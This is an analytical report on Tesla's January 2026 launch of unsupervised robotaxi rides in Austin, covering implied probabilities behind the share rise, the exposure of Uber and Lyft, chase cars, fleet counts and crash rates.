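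The rides were probably some evidence for Optimus, because they suggested that Tesla's approach to AI works outside a test. But at analysts' valuations of Optimus, they can't justify much of the rise in the shares. If an investor accepts Morgan Stanley's $120 a share for a successful Optimus and raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%, that adds $2.40 to a share's value, about an eighth of the $17.91 that Tesla gained on 22 January. An investor who believed Musk's figure of $20 trillion could explain the whole rise with a much smaller change in the chance of success.

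Revenue from robotaxis could also fund Optimus. Longport's *Tesla's "Flywheel"* reported in March that Morgan Stanley saw the two businesses as reinforcing each other. In January, this funding was still a hope. Percoco's team expected Tesla to spend $8.1 billion more than it brought in during 2026, partly because it was building for both businesses at once.

### The chance of success implied by the share price

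The size of Tesla's rise can be turned into a change in investors' confidence, given two assumptions about what the shares would be worth. Take Wedbush's $600 for success. For failure, take the $175 target that Ronald Jewsikow of Guggenheim had in June 2025, as reported by Quartz. If p is the chance of success, then:

price = p × $600 + (1 − p) × $175

Rearranging gives:

p = (price − $175) ÷ $425

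Tesla closed at about $431.45 on 21 January, which implies a 60.3% chance of success. On 22 January it closed at $449.36, which implies a 64.6% chance. The $17.91 rise therefore corresponds to an increase of about four percentage points.

This calculation considers only two outcomes for Tesla, though many others are possible, such as driverless cars succeeding while Optimus fails. The $175 target was seven months old. Neither analyst meant his target as the value of complete success or complete failure, and Ives had a bull case of $800. Both targets are also estimates for a year ahead, and allowing for a return of 8% would raise the gain to about four and a half points. The calculation also assumes that the rides caused the whole rise. The abnormal return alone, 3.2% or about $14, gives a gain of 3.2 points.

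The choice of values matters more than any of these corrections:

| Value if Tesla succeeds | Value if it fails | Chance on 21 January | Chance on 22 January | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 (Black) | $310 (Black) | 63.9% | 73.3% | 9.4 |
| $600 (Wedbush) | $175 (Guggenheim) | 60.3% | 64.6% | 4.2 |
| $860 (Morgan Stanley's bull case) | $145 (its bear case) | 40.1% | 42.6% | 2.5 |
| $1,911 (ARK's 2029 target, less 8% a year) | $175 (Guggenheim) | 14.8% | 15.8% | 1.0 |

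Even fairly weak evidence could produce the four-point gain, from 60.3% to 64.6%. The odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, rose from about 1.52 to about 1.82, or by a factor of 1.2. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, a rise of that size requires the rides to be only 1.2 times as likely if Tesla is going to succeed as if it is going to fail.

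For example, suppose investors thought Tesla had a 60% chance of starting these rides by late January if it was on its way to success, and a 50% chance if it was on its way to failure, since it could still run a few cars with staff following behind. The launch would then justify almost exactly the rise in Tesla's shares that happened. Even a sceptic who saw the launch partly as a publicity exercise could accept that.

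The roughly 60% chance before the announcement is much harder to defend than the increase. An investor who thought the chance should have been 40% would have valued the shares at $345, and the same evidence would have raised that valuation to about $364. On 22 January, this investor would have considered Tesla more promising but still far too expensive.

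## Why Uber and Lyft fell, and whether the fear was justified

If Tesla's robotaxis succeed, many of their passengers will come from Uber and Lyft. Scott Devitt, who covers both companies for Wedbush, warned about driverless competition in a note on 26 January 2026, four days after Tesla's driverless rides began. He estimated that about 40% of Uber's mobility bookings, the amount customers spend on rides, were most at risk. He also thought the market was "underestimating" how much the competition could reduce the value of both companies' future cash flows, Transport Topics reported.

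Devitt cited both Waymo's Miami opening and Tesla's removal of the monitor, according to AllMind AI's *Uber faces long-term risks as Waymo, Tesla advance autonomous ride-hailing*. He also said that many of Uber's own robotaxi partnerships would stay small until late 2026 or 2027, and that Waymo might steer passengers to its own app.

Besides robotaxis, Devitt also warned of softening demand and a lack of catalysts, Kollmann (2026) reported in *Riding Into Uber, Lyft Q4 Earnings With 'Caution'*. His neutral rating on Uber and price target of $78, only 6% below its close on 22 January, were mild for someone who thinks the market is missing a serious threat.

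Wedbush was harsher on Lyft, which it had already downgraded to "underperform" with a target of $16. It considered Lyft more vulnerable because the company sold only rides, and only in the United States, according to Yahoo Finance's *Wedbush Warns of Lyft's (LYFT) Vulnerability to AV Disruption, Overestimated Long-Term Valuation*. (This was slightly out of date, as Lyft had bought Freenow, a European taxi app, in 2025.)

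### How a distant threat lowers today's price

Devitt's argument relies on **discounted cash flow**, a method that values a company by working out what each future year's cash is worth today and adding up the results. Take an invented company that will produce $4 of cash per share next year. The cash grows 8% a year until year 10 and 2% a year after that, and investors want a return of 8% a year. Next year's cash is worth:

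$4.00 ÷ 1.08 = $3.70

Until year 10, the cash grows at the same rate investors use to discount it, so each year's cash is also worth $3.70 today, and the ten years together are worth about $37.

Analysts call the value of all the later years the **terminal value**. For cash that grows at a steady rate forever, the standard formula divides the next year's cash by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. Here that is 1.02 ÷ (0.08 − 0.02), or 17 times the cash of year 10. The terminal value is worth 17 × $3.70, or about $63 today, and the share is worth $100.

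| What happens | Years 1 and 2 | Years 3 to 10 | After year 10 | Value of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robotaxis | $7.41 | $29.63 | $62.96 | $100.00 |
| Robotaxis take 20% of the cash from year 3 | $7.41 | $23.70 | $50.37 | $81.48 |
| Robotaxis take 30% of the cash from year 11 | $7.41 | $29.63 | $44.07 | $81.11 |
| Robotaxis add 20% to the cash from year 3 | $7.41 | $35.56 | $75.56 | $118.52 |

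In the third row, the company loses nothing for ten years, but its shares are still worth 19% less today. Strong results in 2026 therefore can't show that investors were wrong to sell in January.

In the example, the company's share would fall 1.6%, as Lyft's did on 22 January, if investors raised the chance of the second row by eight or nine percentage points. That is a large increase for two or three cars in Austin. If investors feared that robotaxis would make the share worthless, an increase of less than two points would be enough.

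### How much of Uber is exposed?

Uber answered the critics when it reported its results on 4 February. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said in Uber's *Q4 2025 Earnings Call* (2026) that 60% of mobility bookings came from outside the United States. That leaves 40% inside the country, which matches Devitt's figure, but he may not have been referring to the American share. Wedbush gave a similar figure for Lyft, according to AllMind AI's *Lyft downgraded by analysts on autonomous vehicle risks*, and far more than 40% of Lyft's business is American.

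Uber said its 20 largest US cities accounted for only 30% of its US bookings and 25% of its US profit. If the same 30% applies to rides, those cities make up about 12% of Uber's mobility bookings worldwide. In the last quarter of 2025, that would have been $3.3 billion, or 6% of everything customers spent on Uber. Devitt's 40% of mobility bookings would have been $11 billion, or 20% of all spending.

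Which figure is better depends on where robotaxis can go. Balaji Krishnamurthy, Uber's incoming finance chief, said robotaxis were unlikely to reach places outside the top 20 cities "for a long time to come". That is plausible for Waymo, which has expanded city by city. But Tesla says it can run driverless rides well beyond dense city centres because its software learns from customers' cars all over the country, as Molla pointed out in *Uber has some autonomous ride-hailing lessons for Tesla*. If that is true, Uber's smaller markets are much more exposed to robotaxis than Krishnamurthy suggested. Uber's investors therefore had reason to care about even a few unsupervised Teslas.

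### The replies about timing

Jefferies told clients in early January to buy Uber. It expected robotaxis to have "nearly zero impact on growth through 2027", according to The Rideshare Guy, a site about ride-hailing. Jefferies calculated that even if Waymo reached its target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026, those rides would make up 1.2% of American ride-hailing and slow the growth of Uber's bookings by about a tenth of a percentage point.

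The 1.2% may be a little low. A million rides a week is 52 million a year, or 1.8% of the roughly 2.9 billion US rides that Wolfe Research's *UBER, LYFT Deep Dive* (2025) implies for 2026. Either way, Jefferies was right that Waymo was too small to hurt Uber's total bookings in the near future.

But Jefferies and Devitt barely disagreed. In the example above, the first two years are worth $7.41 of a $100 share, so an investor could accept everything Jefferies said about 2026 and 2027 and still worry about the other $92.59. In late March, Ken Gawrelski of Wells Fargo likewise called any real effect a "2027-and-beyond" story. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber Price Target Cut by Wells Fargo to $95* (2026) overstated the case when it said this "removes a major investor overhang", because a delay reduces the damage very little. If robotaxis begin taking 20% of the example company's cash in year 4 instead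 of year 3, the damage only falls from $18.52 to $17.78 a share.

How fast robotaxis grow afterwards matters more. Waymo's paid rides grew from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 450,000 in December. If Waymo reached a million at the end of 2026 and then doubled every year, it would give 16 million a week by the end of 2030, about 15% of the market that Wolfe Research forecasts for that year. Few businesses double four years in a row, and Wolfe expected robotaxis booked outside Uber and Lyft to have only about 9% of the market by then.

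Even with that 9%, Wolfe forecast that Uber's American rides would double from 1.7 billion in 2025 to 3.4 billion in 2030, and that Lyft's would nearly double. Both would lose market share, but the market would grow quickly enough to make up for it. Wolfe expected this to reduce profit only modestly in the long run. It called Tesla a "big swing factor" and doubted that the company could build robotaxis quickly.

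San Francisco is the best place to look for early damage, because Waymo has gone furthest there. In the part of the city where Waymo operates, Wolfe estimated these shares of rides:

| Company | December 2023 | Mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | 66.2% | 54.8% |
| Lyft | 30.3% | 23.1% |
| Waymo | 3.6% | 22.1% |

Khosrowshahi said that Uber's San Francisco bookings were growing faster than before. That could be true even though Uber's share of rides fell. Uber's rides in that area would have held steady if the whole market had grown 21% over those 18 months, and Lyft's would have if it had grown 31%. Some new customers probably came because they wanted to try a robotaxi. Uber might have grown more without Waymo, but nobody can observe that.

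### Whose app will passengers use?

Wolfe's figures for a single ride show why investors care about partnerships. The driver gets about $15 of a $20 fare, and the ride-hailing company keeps about $3 after insurance and other costs. If a robotaxi company supplied the same ride through Uber and paid the 15% commission Wolfe assumes, Uber would also collect $3. Uber would save on insurance but might have to help clean and charge the cars. If the passenger booked through the robotaxi company's own app, Uber would get nothing.

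Robotaxis would therefore do Uber little harm as long as their owners needed it to find passengers. Khosrowshahi argued that they would need it. Demand for rides is very uneven, so a company with enough robotaxis for Friday night will have many idle on Tuesday morning. Uber can use robotaxis for the steady part of demand and human drivers for the peaks. He said that robotaxis on Uber's app completed 30% more trips a day than those on standalone apps.

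Wolfe's estimates support this number. They put each Waymo at about 28 trips a day in Austin, where passengers booked through Uber, and 21 or 22 in San Francisco. But Waymo had only about 134 cars in Austin, compared with 800 in the San Francisco Bay Area. A small fleet is easier to keep busy, so Uber's app may not explain the whole difference. Molla also noted that Khosrowshahi was defending his own business.

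Waymo's choices suggest that it doesn't need Uber everywhere. Wolfe had expected Waymo to launch in Dallas on Uber's app, but Waymo chose its own app, with the car-rental company Avis looking after the cars. Waymo partnered with Moove in Miami and with Lyft in Nashville, where the cars would be available on both Lyft's app and Waymo's, according to The Road to Autonomy, a newsletter. The newsletter predicted that Waymo would eventually offer its own app in Austin and Atlanta too.

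Conor Cunningham, an analyst at the research firm Melius, downgraded Uber's shares from hold to sell on 5 January, with a price target of $73. He expected growing competition to reduce Uber's returns whether it worked with robotaxi companies or against them, according to FMP's *Melius downgrades Uber to sell warns of rising autonomous vehicle competition* (2026). He said the shares looked cheap only if growth continued as before, and that they could fall if Waymo or Tesla expanded further on their own. Seventeen days after the downgrade, Tesla started its unsupervised rides and Waymo opened in Miami.

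In early February, Cunningham had the only sell rating on Uber, against 51 buys and 11 holds. Fund manager Ross Gerber was also telling clients to sell Uber, which he said had "the most to lose from Tesla and Waymo", although he thought the full effect was a few years off.

Uber's defence is to sign enough suppliers that it doesn't depend on any one of them. By September 2025 it had announced at least a dozen robotaxi partners, compared with Lyft's six. The largest deal was for 20,000 cars built by Lucid, an electric carmaker, with software from Nuro. By February 2026 Uber had commitments for at least 65,000 robotaxis from all its partners, according to The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*.

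Very few of them had arrived by the end of the year. In November Khosrowshahi expected about 700 fully driverless cars on Uber's app by the end of 2026 and more than 2,000 in 2027, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). The 700 cars are about 1% of the 65,000. Waymo probably supplied many of them, since Khosrowshahi had already counted "hundreds" of driverless cars in Austin and Atlanta in February.

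The strategy is also expensive. In April Uber committed more than $10 billion to buying and investing in self-driving cars, about as much as its free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) in 2025. It will have to own many of the early cars because nobody knows yet what a used robotaxi is worth, according to a summary of its November earnings call by Equibles, a market-data site. Uber, whose drivers supply their own cars, is therefore taking on one of its competitors' main costs.

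### What the shares did after 22 January

Uber and Lyft both fell sharply within three weeks, but only Lyft had recovered by November.

| Date in 2026 | Uber | Lyft | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | $82.56 | $18.20 | Tesla starts unsupervised rides, Waymo opens in Miami |
| 11 February | | $13.99 | Lyft's results |
| 30 March | $69.11 | | Wells Fargo cuts its target for Uber |
| April | | $14.71 (intraday) | Uber and Lyft robotaxi deals |
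| 4 November | | $18.65 (intraday) | Uber's results |
| 6 November | | $16.82 (intraday) | Lyft's results |
| 13 November | $69.69 | | |
| 18 November | | $18.06 (intraday) | |
| 20 November | $63.48 | | The S&P 500 falls 3% |

By 3 February Uber was about 22% below its record close of October 2025. Tesla's rides can't have caused much of that fall, because on 22 January the shares had already closed 19% below their 52-week high of $101.99. Earlier robotaxi news probably caused more of it. Jefferies blamed Waymo's expansion and Tesla's progress for a 17% drop between late September and early January. Uber had also given a slightly disappointing profit forecast in November.

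Uber's shares dropped about 5.4% more after its results on 4 February, according to AllMind AI. Adjusted profit was 71 cents a share, against the 75 analysts had expected, and the profit forecast was weak. Briefing.com's *Story Stocks* also blamed the sudden departure of the finance chief. These are ordinary reasons for a share to fall, and none of them involves robotaxis.

Lyft fell 17% on 11 February, its worst day since August 2024. TTNews' *Lyft Falls Sharply on Profitability Concerns* attributed the fall to a weak profit forecast and low revenue, and mentioned Waymo only as a longer-term worry for some investors. Revenue was $170 million less than analysts expected, and legal settlements over the status of drivers accounted for $168 million of the shortfall.

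Lyft had also provided 243.5 million rides in the quarter, 13.1 million fewer than expected. Robotaxis can't explain that either, because Waymo, at 450,000 rides a week, gave only about 6 million rides in a whole quarter, less than half the shortfall. Robotaxi fears may have made shareholders quicker to sell, but they had plenty of other reasons in Lyft's results.

Robotaxi news could also push the shares up. Barchart reported that Lyft rose 6.9% during trading in April after its subsidiary Flexdrive began servicing Waymo's cars in Nashville and Uber announced its $10 billion commitment. Investors evidently still thought robotaxis could help companies involved in them.

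In November the two companies reported strong demand. Uber's trips rose 16%, its bookings 20% to $59.8 billion and its adjusted profit per share 35% (secwatch.observer, *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B*, 2026). Lyft's bookings rose 17%, and its number of riders reached a record (24/7 Wall St., *Lyft Q3 2026*, 2026). Lyft's shares still fell 8% the next morning, which FinancialContent's *Why Lyft (LYFT) stock is nosediving* (2026) attributed to $117.9 million of legal, tax and regulatory costs. Lyft said robotaxis weren't hurting its business and that it would expand the Waymo fleet in Nashville (Garza, *Lyft (NASDAQ:LYFT) Shares Up 11.9%*, 2026).

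### Was fear of robotaxis the reason?

Uber closed at $69.69 on 13 November, down 14.7% for the year, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 had gained 10.6%. On 20 November it closed at $63.48, a one-year low, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uber Falls to a Fresh One-Year Low at $63.48* (2026). That was below both Devitt's $78 target and Cunningham's $73 target.

If Devitt is right, we would expect the share price to fall even as bookings rise. In early February investors were paying about $17 for each dollar of Uber's yearly free cash flow ($168 billion for the company, divided by $9.8 billion). By 13 November the cash flow had grown to $10.4 billion, but investors were paying less than $14 for each dollar of it because they had become less willing to pay for Uber's future.

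Slower growth and higher interest rates can also lower the price investors pay for each dollar of free cash flow. Uber's free cash flow had grown 42% in 2025 and was now growing much more slowly. If higher rates led investors in the invented company to want a return of 10% a year instead of 8%, its share would be worth $73 instead of $100, even without any robotaxis. Higher rates could explain part of the fall, but probably not all of it, because the wider market rose.

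Chance could also explain part of Uber's fall. Uber lost 23% between 22 January and 20 November, while the S&P 500 was almost unchanged. Uber's volatility is 34.5% a year, or about 31% over ten months. If its returns follow a bell curve, a share this volatile falls at least that much in about one ten-month period in five.

Lyft's share price is the strongest evidence against blaming robotaxis for Uber's fall. Wedbush thought Lyft was more exposed than Uber, but Lyft traded at $18.06 on 18 November, within 1% of its price on 22 January, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lyft Rises 8.1% Intraday While Uber Gains Just 2.35%* (2026). If a growing fear of robotaxis had been the main reason for Uber's fall, Lyft should have fallen further. Investors may have already marked Lyft down before January. Or the Nashville deal may have made Waymo look more like a partner, while Uber was spending billions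 to find alternatives.

JPMorgan's point that "headline risk" makes Uber's shares volatile fits some of the short swings. It fits the whole year less well, because Uber's shares stayed down even though the company reported good results. Investors either had a lasting worry about Uber or misjudged it for a long time, and we can't tell which from ten months of share prices.

The strong results don't show whether the fear was justified either, because robotaxis made up only about 0.1% of the world's ride-hailing trips in February, and even Devitt was worried mainly about later years. Robotaxis were still too rare to have had much effect on Uber's third-quarter figures. Its revenue grew only half as fast as its bookings, which could be an early sign that competition was reducing its share of each fare, but its adjusted operating profit reached a record 3.9% of bookings.

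Better evidence would come from cities where passengers can choose between Uber and a large robotaxi fleet. Austin and Atlanta will be a good test if Waymo starts taking bookings there through its own app. According to the Miami Herald, Uber still had to prove that robotaxis would bring it more bookings without lowering its share of the fare or letting its partners take the customers. Meanwhile, Uber's rides business abroad grew more slowly than expected in the third quarter because it couldn't find enough drivers.

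## What was driving in Austin after the announcement, January to April 2026

Tesla's threat to Uber and Lyft, and much of the optimism behind its share price, depended on it expanding from a few cars without safety monitors to thousands. The number of these cars hardly grew in the first weeks. Molla, in *The vast majority of Tesla Robotaxi rides in Austin*, wrote that observers had put the number at two in January, out of roughly 45 robotaxis in the city.

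### The chase cars

Joe Tegtmeyer, who posted videos of the first rides on X, pointed out the chase car and said in a video, "I think they're using that for validation." BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* quoted the video and reported that Musk had replied to it. Electrek's *Tesla didn’t remove the Robotaxi ‘safety monitor’* described Tegtmeyer's footage of two robotaxis, each with a black Tesla close behind. Tesla had only two or three robotaxis without monitors, so the two in the footage were most or all of them.

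Six days later, Musk confirmed the chase cars but told investors they were gone. He said that as of "maybe yesterday or so" nobody was following the robotaxis, according to the transcript in MarketBeat's *Tesla Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). If that is right, the chase cars were gone after about five days, and an ice storm had shut the service for two of those days. Outsiders could hardly check his claim because so few passengers were getting unsupervised rides.

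Electrek said that Tesla hadn't removed the safety monitor, only moved the monitor to another car. That criticism is fairer about cost than about safety. A monitor in the front seat can stop the car at once, while someone in the car behind has a worse view and would need some kind of remote control. SlashGear's *This City Is Letting Tesla's Robotaxis Drive Unsupervised* noted that Tesla hadn't explained what the following cars were for. If the staff in them had no remote control, they could do little except help after a crash, and Tesla was trusting its software much more than before.

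SlashGear also pointed out that even a complete 14-minute video of a ride can't prove the car was unsupervised. A camera in the back seat shows an empty front seat, but not whether someone in an office is watching.

### Counting the cars without monitors

Tesla doesn't publish the size of its fleet, so most counts come from Robotaxi Tracker. An engineering student at Texas A&M University built the tracker by reverse-engineering Tesla's ride app, Landymore reported in *The Number of Robotaxis Tesla Is Actually Running Will Make You Snort*. Its data comes mainly from riders whose trips it logs automatically, plus other sightings and public information, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*.

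The tracker can miss a car that none of its contributors ride in or notice. In August 2026 its creator found that it had been missing many cars, so its winter counts are best read as minimums. He interned on Tesla's Robotaxi team that summer, but the winter counts predate the internship.

David Moss, a Tesla enthusiast, took as many rides as he could to find an unsupervised car. By 28 January he had taken 42, all with a safety monitor, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s ‘unsupervised’ Robotaxis vanish a week after pre-earnings announcement*. On the last five, the monitor was in the driver's seat instead of the passenger seat, which looks like a step backwards.

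Electrek took this as a sign that Tesla had scaled back or paused the unsupervised rides. Moss's bad luck is weaker evidence than it sounds. If two of 45 cars had no monitor and he was equally likely to get any of them, the chance of 42 monitored rides in a row was:

(43 ÷ 45)^42 = 0.15

So he had about a one in seven chance of missing two cars that were working normally all week. That chance was higher if he took some rides outside the small area around South Congress Avenue and Lamar Street where Tesla ran those cars. Electrek's *Tesla 'Robotaxi' status check* describes that area and reports that he got an unsupervised ride after 58 tries.

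The storm is another innocent explanation, but it doesn't account for the monitored cars Moss was still getting after the service restarted. The storm reached Austin on 24 January, two days after the announcement. Tesla's robotaxis stop running even in ordinary rain, so the company probably wouldn't have sent its first driverless cars onto icy roads.

Gizmodo (2026) suspected that Tesla was giving preview rides to loyal influencers, but acknowledged that ordinary customers might be getting rides without posting about them. Musk told investors that these were paid rides and were "randomly selected". The first videos came from a former Tesla engineer and from Tegtmeyer, which fits Gizmodo's suspicion, but enthusiasts are also the people most likely to seek a ride and film it.

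More than a month after the announcement, Molla reported that Jefferies analysts had taken 15 rides in Austin and found no monitor on two of them. With so small a sample, the true share of rides without a monitor could have been anywhere from about 2% to 40%. The analysts are probably the most neutral observers here, although Jefferies was recommending Uber's shares in January. They also found that Tesla's rides were cheaper than Waymo's or an ordinary Uber, but that waits and trips were notably longer.

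| When | Observer | What they found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Outside observers, including Robotaxi Tracker | 2 or 3 of about 45 to 50 cars had no monitor | Misses cars that nobody reports |
| By 28 January | David Moss | No unsupervised car in 42 rides | One rider, during a week with a storm |
| Soon afterwards | David Moss | First unsupervised ride after 58 tries | The same |
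| More than a month after the announcement | Jefferies | 2 of 15 rides unsupervised | Few rides |
| The same time | Robotaxi Tracker | 8 unsupervised cars identified, 1 seen in the past week | Misses cars that nobody reports |
| Later | Robotaxi Tracker | At least 4 of the 8 unseen for 30 days, 37 robotaxis in total | The same |

The last count comes from Jalopnik's *Tesla's 'Fleet' Of Unsupervised Robotaxis In Texas Appears To Have Been Cut*, which concluded that Tesla had only four unsupervised cars left. The data don't establish that, because a car can carry passengers for a month without being spotted by anyone who uses the tracker. But even if the tracker missed half the unsupervised cars, there would be only 16 instead of eight, and monitored cars are the majority in every row.

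Most of the fleet wasn't on the road much either. In January the tracker usually showed fewer than ten robotaxis running at once, according to Electrek's *Tesla starts Robotaxi rides without safety monitor in Austin*. Over one 48-hour period in February, passengers could get a ride during only 19% of operating hours.

### A cautious start or a publicity stunt?

Electrek thought the announcement was mainly for shareholders. Musk made it six days before Tesla reported its results and just before a storm that made his claim hard to check. Electrek compared the announcement to a June 2025 delivery in which a Model Y drove itself 15 miles from the factory to a customer's home. Tesla publicised that trip heavily and, by Electrek's account, never repeated it.

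Tesla presented its small start as deliberate. Elluswamy wrote on the day of the announcement that only "a few" cars were unsupervised and that their share would increase over time. Musk told investors that Tesla was being "very cautious" because it wanted no injuries or serious accidents. Electrek conceded that a gradual start would be the responsible approach, and that Waymo had also begun with safety drivers and removed them step by step.

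Elluswamy's post is a good defence on the number of cars but none on the chase cars. Neither he nor Musk mentioned the chase cars that day, while Tesla's account called the ride "full unsupervised".

The timing proves little about Musk's motives. He had promised these rides by the end of December, so late January may just be when Tesla was ready, and he couldn't control the weather. If he meant to lift the share price before the results, it didn't work, because Tesla closed on 28 January only two cents above its price on the day before the announcement. He could also have been cautious about the cars while still choosing the date opportunistically.

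The ratio in the following weeks is better evidence. Musk told investors on 28 January that they would see the amount of autonomy "increase dramatically, I think, every month". More than a month later, Molla judged that the number of cars without monitors had either stayed about the same or fallen. So Tesla was cautious, as it said, but Musk was wrong about how quickly autonomy would increase.

In April, Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) described Austin as "Ramping Unsupervised". The company had enlarged the area where the unsupervised cars could drive and had just started similar rides in Dallas and Houston. Paid robotaxi miles nearly doubled from the previous quarter. But that total includes monitored rides in Austin and rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, where every car had a safety driver, so it doesn't measure how fast unsupervised mileage was growing.

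### The crash record

The first version of Bloomberg's story about the launch, which Claims Journal (2026) carried, said that Tesla had reported eight crashes in six months of 2025. A later version from Bloomberg News said nine. Tesla reports them to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, which requires carmakers to report certain crashes involving automated driving. By 17 February the total was 14, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026).

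The fleet's crash rate is uncertain because its mileage is uncertain. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* put the mileage at about 500,000 by November, or one crash every 55,000 miles. In February, Electrek put the November figure at 700,000 miles and estimated 800,000 by mid-January, as quoted by DSHR's Blog (2026). With 14 crashes, 800,000 miles gives one every 57,000 miles. But Tesla had reported just over 600,000 paid miles through the end of 2025, so 700,000 by November must be too high. If the mid-January figure was 650,000, the fleet was crashing once every 46,000 miles.

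How bad this looks depends on which human drivers it is set against:

| Human crashes counted | Miles per crash | Robotaxi crash rate at one per 57,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Those reported to the police | 500,000 | 8.8 times as high |
| Minor collisions, by Tesla's own figure | 229,000 | 4.0 times as high |
| Police-reported crashes plus an estimate of the rest | 200,000 | 3.5 times as high |

This is why Fortune (2026) could report a crash rate eight times that of human drivers, while *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026) had reported nearly four times. *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (EVXL, 2026) gives both figures.

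Until May, outsiders couldn't tell how serious the crashes were, because Tesla marked every description as confidential business information. Other robotaxi companies published theirs. Tesla then released the descriptions of all 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, which Electrek reproduced in *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*.

The 17 crashes were mostly minor. The fastest happened at 27 mph, and only one person needed hospital treatment. In eight of them, another road user ran into the Tesla, usually while it was standing still. In another eight, the Tesla hit something stationary, such as a kerb, a pole or a parked tow truck. Human remote operators were driving in two of those eight, after the software had got stuck. One drove into a metal fence and the other into a construction barricade. The remaining crash involved a dog, which ran away.

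The 500,000-mile benchmark is unfair to Tesla because few human drivers would call the police after touching a kerb at 2 mph. Human averages also include motorway driving, which has fewer crashes per mile than driving on city streets. Leaving out the eight crashes that other people caused would be just as unfair, because the human averages include drivers who weren't at fault.

Another problem is that the estimates divide all crashes by paid miles only. Robotaxis also drive without passengers, and only five of the 17 crash descriptions mention a passenger, so the true rate per mile must be lower than the estimates.

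Waymo makes a better comparison, because it reports to the same regulator under the same rules. Electrek put Waymo's rate at one crash every 98,600 miles. Tesla's Austin fleet had 14 crashes in 800,000 paid miles. If 40% of the fleet's total miles were unpaid, which is a guess, its rate would be about one crash every 95,000 miles, close to Waymo's. Tesla would still be well behind, because every Tesla that crashed had a monitor aboard, while Waymo's cars had nobody aboard to prevent a crash.

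None of the 17 crashes involved a car without a monitor, but this is very weak evidence that unmonitored cars were safer. Even if eight of them had each driven 100 miles a day throughout February and March, they would have covered only about 47,000 miles. At the monitored fleet's crash rate, the expected number of crashes over that distance is less than one.

The crash rate mattered to investors mainly because it could limit expansion. At one crash per 57,000 miles, a fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would have nearly two crashes a day. Most would be scrapes, but Tesla would have to explain them to regulators and passengers in every new city.

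### The results of 28 January

Tesla's adjusted quarterly profit was 50 cents a share, slightly above the forecast of 45 cents. Taneja, the finance chief, also announced a surprisingly large spending plan of more than $20 billion in 2026 for factories, AI computers and more robotaxis and Optimus robots. Tesla had spent $8.5 billion in 2025, according to LexisNexis. The 2026 figure didn't include a possible solar-cell factory.

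Tesla could afford this because it had $44.1 billion in cash and investments, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q4 Earnings* (2026). But its operations had generated only about $14.7 billion in cash in 2025, so it would have to draw on its reserves or earn much more.

Tesla planned to launch robotaxis in seven new cities in the first half of 2026: Dallas, Houston, Phoenix, Miami, Orlando, Tampa and Las Vegas. If regulators agreed, Musk expected to have fully autonomous cars in 25% to 50% of the country before 2027. He said Tesla was already running 500 or more robotaxis. Independent trackers found only about 200, though they may have missed some.

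Taneja also said that nearly 70% of the 1.1 million FSD customers had paid for the software up front. That left only about 330,000 paying monthly. Tesla was ending the up-front option, which he said would reduce its profit margin on cars in the short term.

### Tesla's share price from 23 January to mid-April

The gain of 22 January was gone within three trading days. Most of the prices here are from TensorWave Stock Dashboard (2026), and those after 2 April are from Stock Alarm (2026).

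| Date | Tesla's close | Compared with 22 January | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 January | $431.44 | −4.0% | |
| 22 January | $449.36 | | Unsupervised rides begin |
| 23 January | $449.06 | −0.1% | More reports of chase cars |
| 26 January | $435.20 | −3.2% | |
| 27 January | $430.90 | −4.1% | |
| 28 January | $431.46 | −4.0% | Results, after the close |
| 29 January | $416.56 | −7.3% | |
| 30 January | $430.41 | −4.2% | |
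| 17 February | $410.63 | −8.6% | Crash count reaches 14 |
| 2 April | $360.59 | −19.8% | |
| 8 April | $343.25 | −23.6% | |
| 15 April | $391.95 | −12.8% | |

The chase cars had no visible effect on Tesla's share price. Post IDs on X encode the posting time, and the ID of the Tegtmeyer video that The Drive linked to gives 1:51 p.m. in New York, more than two hours before the market closed. The shares still rose over the last hour and a half of trading. Electrek reported on the chase cars that day, and The Drive followed on Friday, when the shares barely moved.

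Few investors may have noticed the chase cars, since The Drive wrote that their presence "was not widely reported". Alternatively, investors may have noticed and not cared. That would be reasonable for anyone whose valuation depended on millions of robotaxis in the 2030s, because a few days of chase cars would matter to them only as a hint about how far Tesla trusted its software.

Tesla's shares fell on the following Monday and Tuesday, before the results and before Electrek reported Moss's fruitless search. Over the three trading days, they fell 4.1%. Tesla's daily moves have a standard deviation of 2.9%, which implies a standard deviation of about 5% over three days, so a fall of this size can be explained by ordinary variation, without supposing that investors had overreacted to the announcement and then reconsidered.

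After the results, Tesla's shares rose about 3.5% in evening trading, then lost half of that gain after Taneja described the planned spending. On 29 January they closed down 3.45%, which cut Tesla's market value by about $50 billion. That was more than four times the planned increase in spending, so the 2026 budget alone couldn't justify the fall, even if Tesla wasted every extra dollar. The next day the shares recovered nearly all of the loss.

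Tesla's shares didn't get back to $449.36, though. Their average close in February was $412.98, according to StatMuse, and from 29 January to mid-April they never closed as high as they had on the day before the announcement. News of the 14 crashes seems to have made little difference. Bloomberg published it at 2:25 p.m. New York time on 17 February. The shares fell 1.6% that day and rose slightly the next.

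By 8 April Tesla's share price had fallen $106 from its close on 22 January, about six times what it had gained that day, so investors reversing their response to the rides cannot explain most of the fall. Car sales are one possible cause. Tesla delivered 358,023 cars in the first quarter, 6% more than a year earlier but 14% fewer than in the previous quarter, and it built about 50,000 more than it delivered.

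## Tesla's expansion and its share price, April to December 2026

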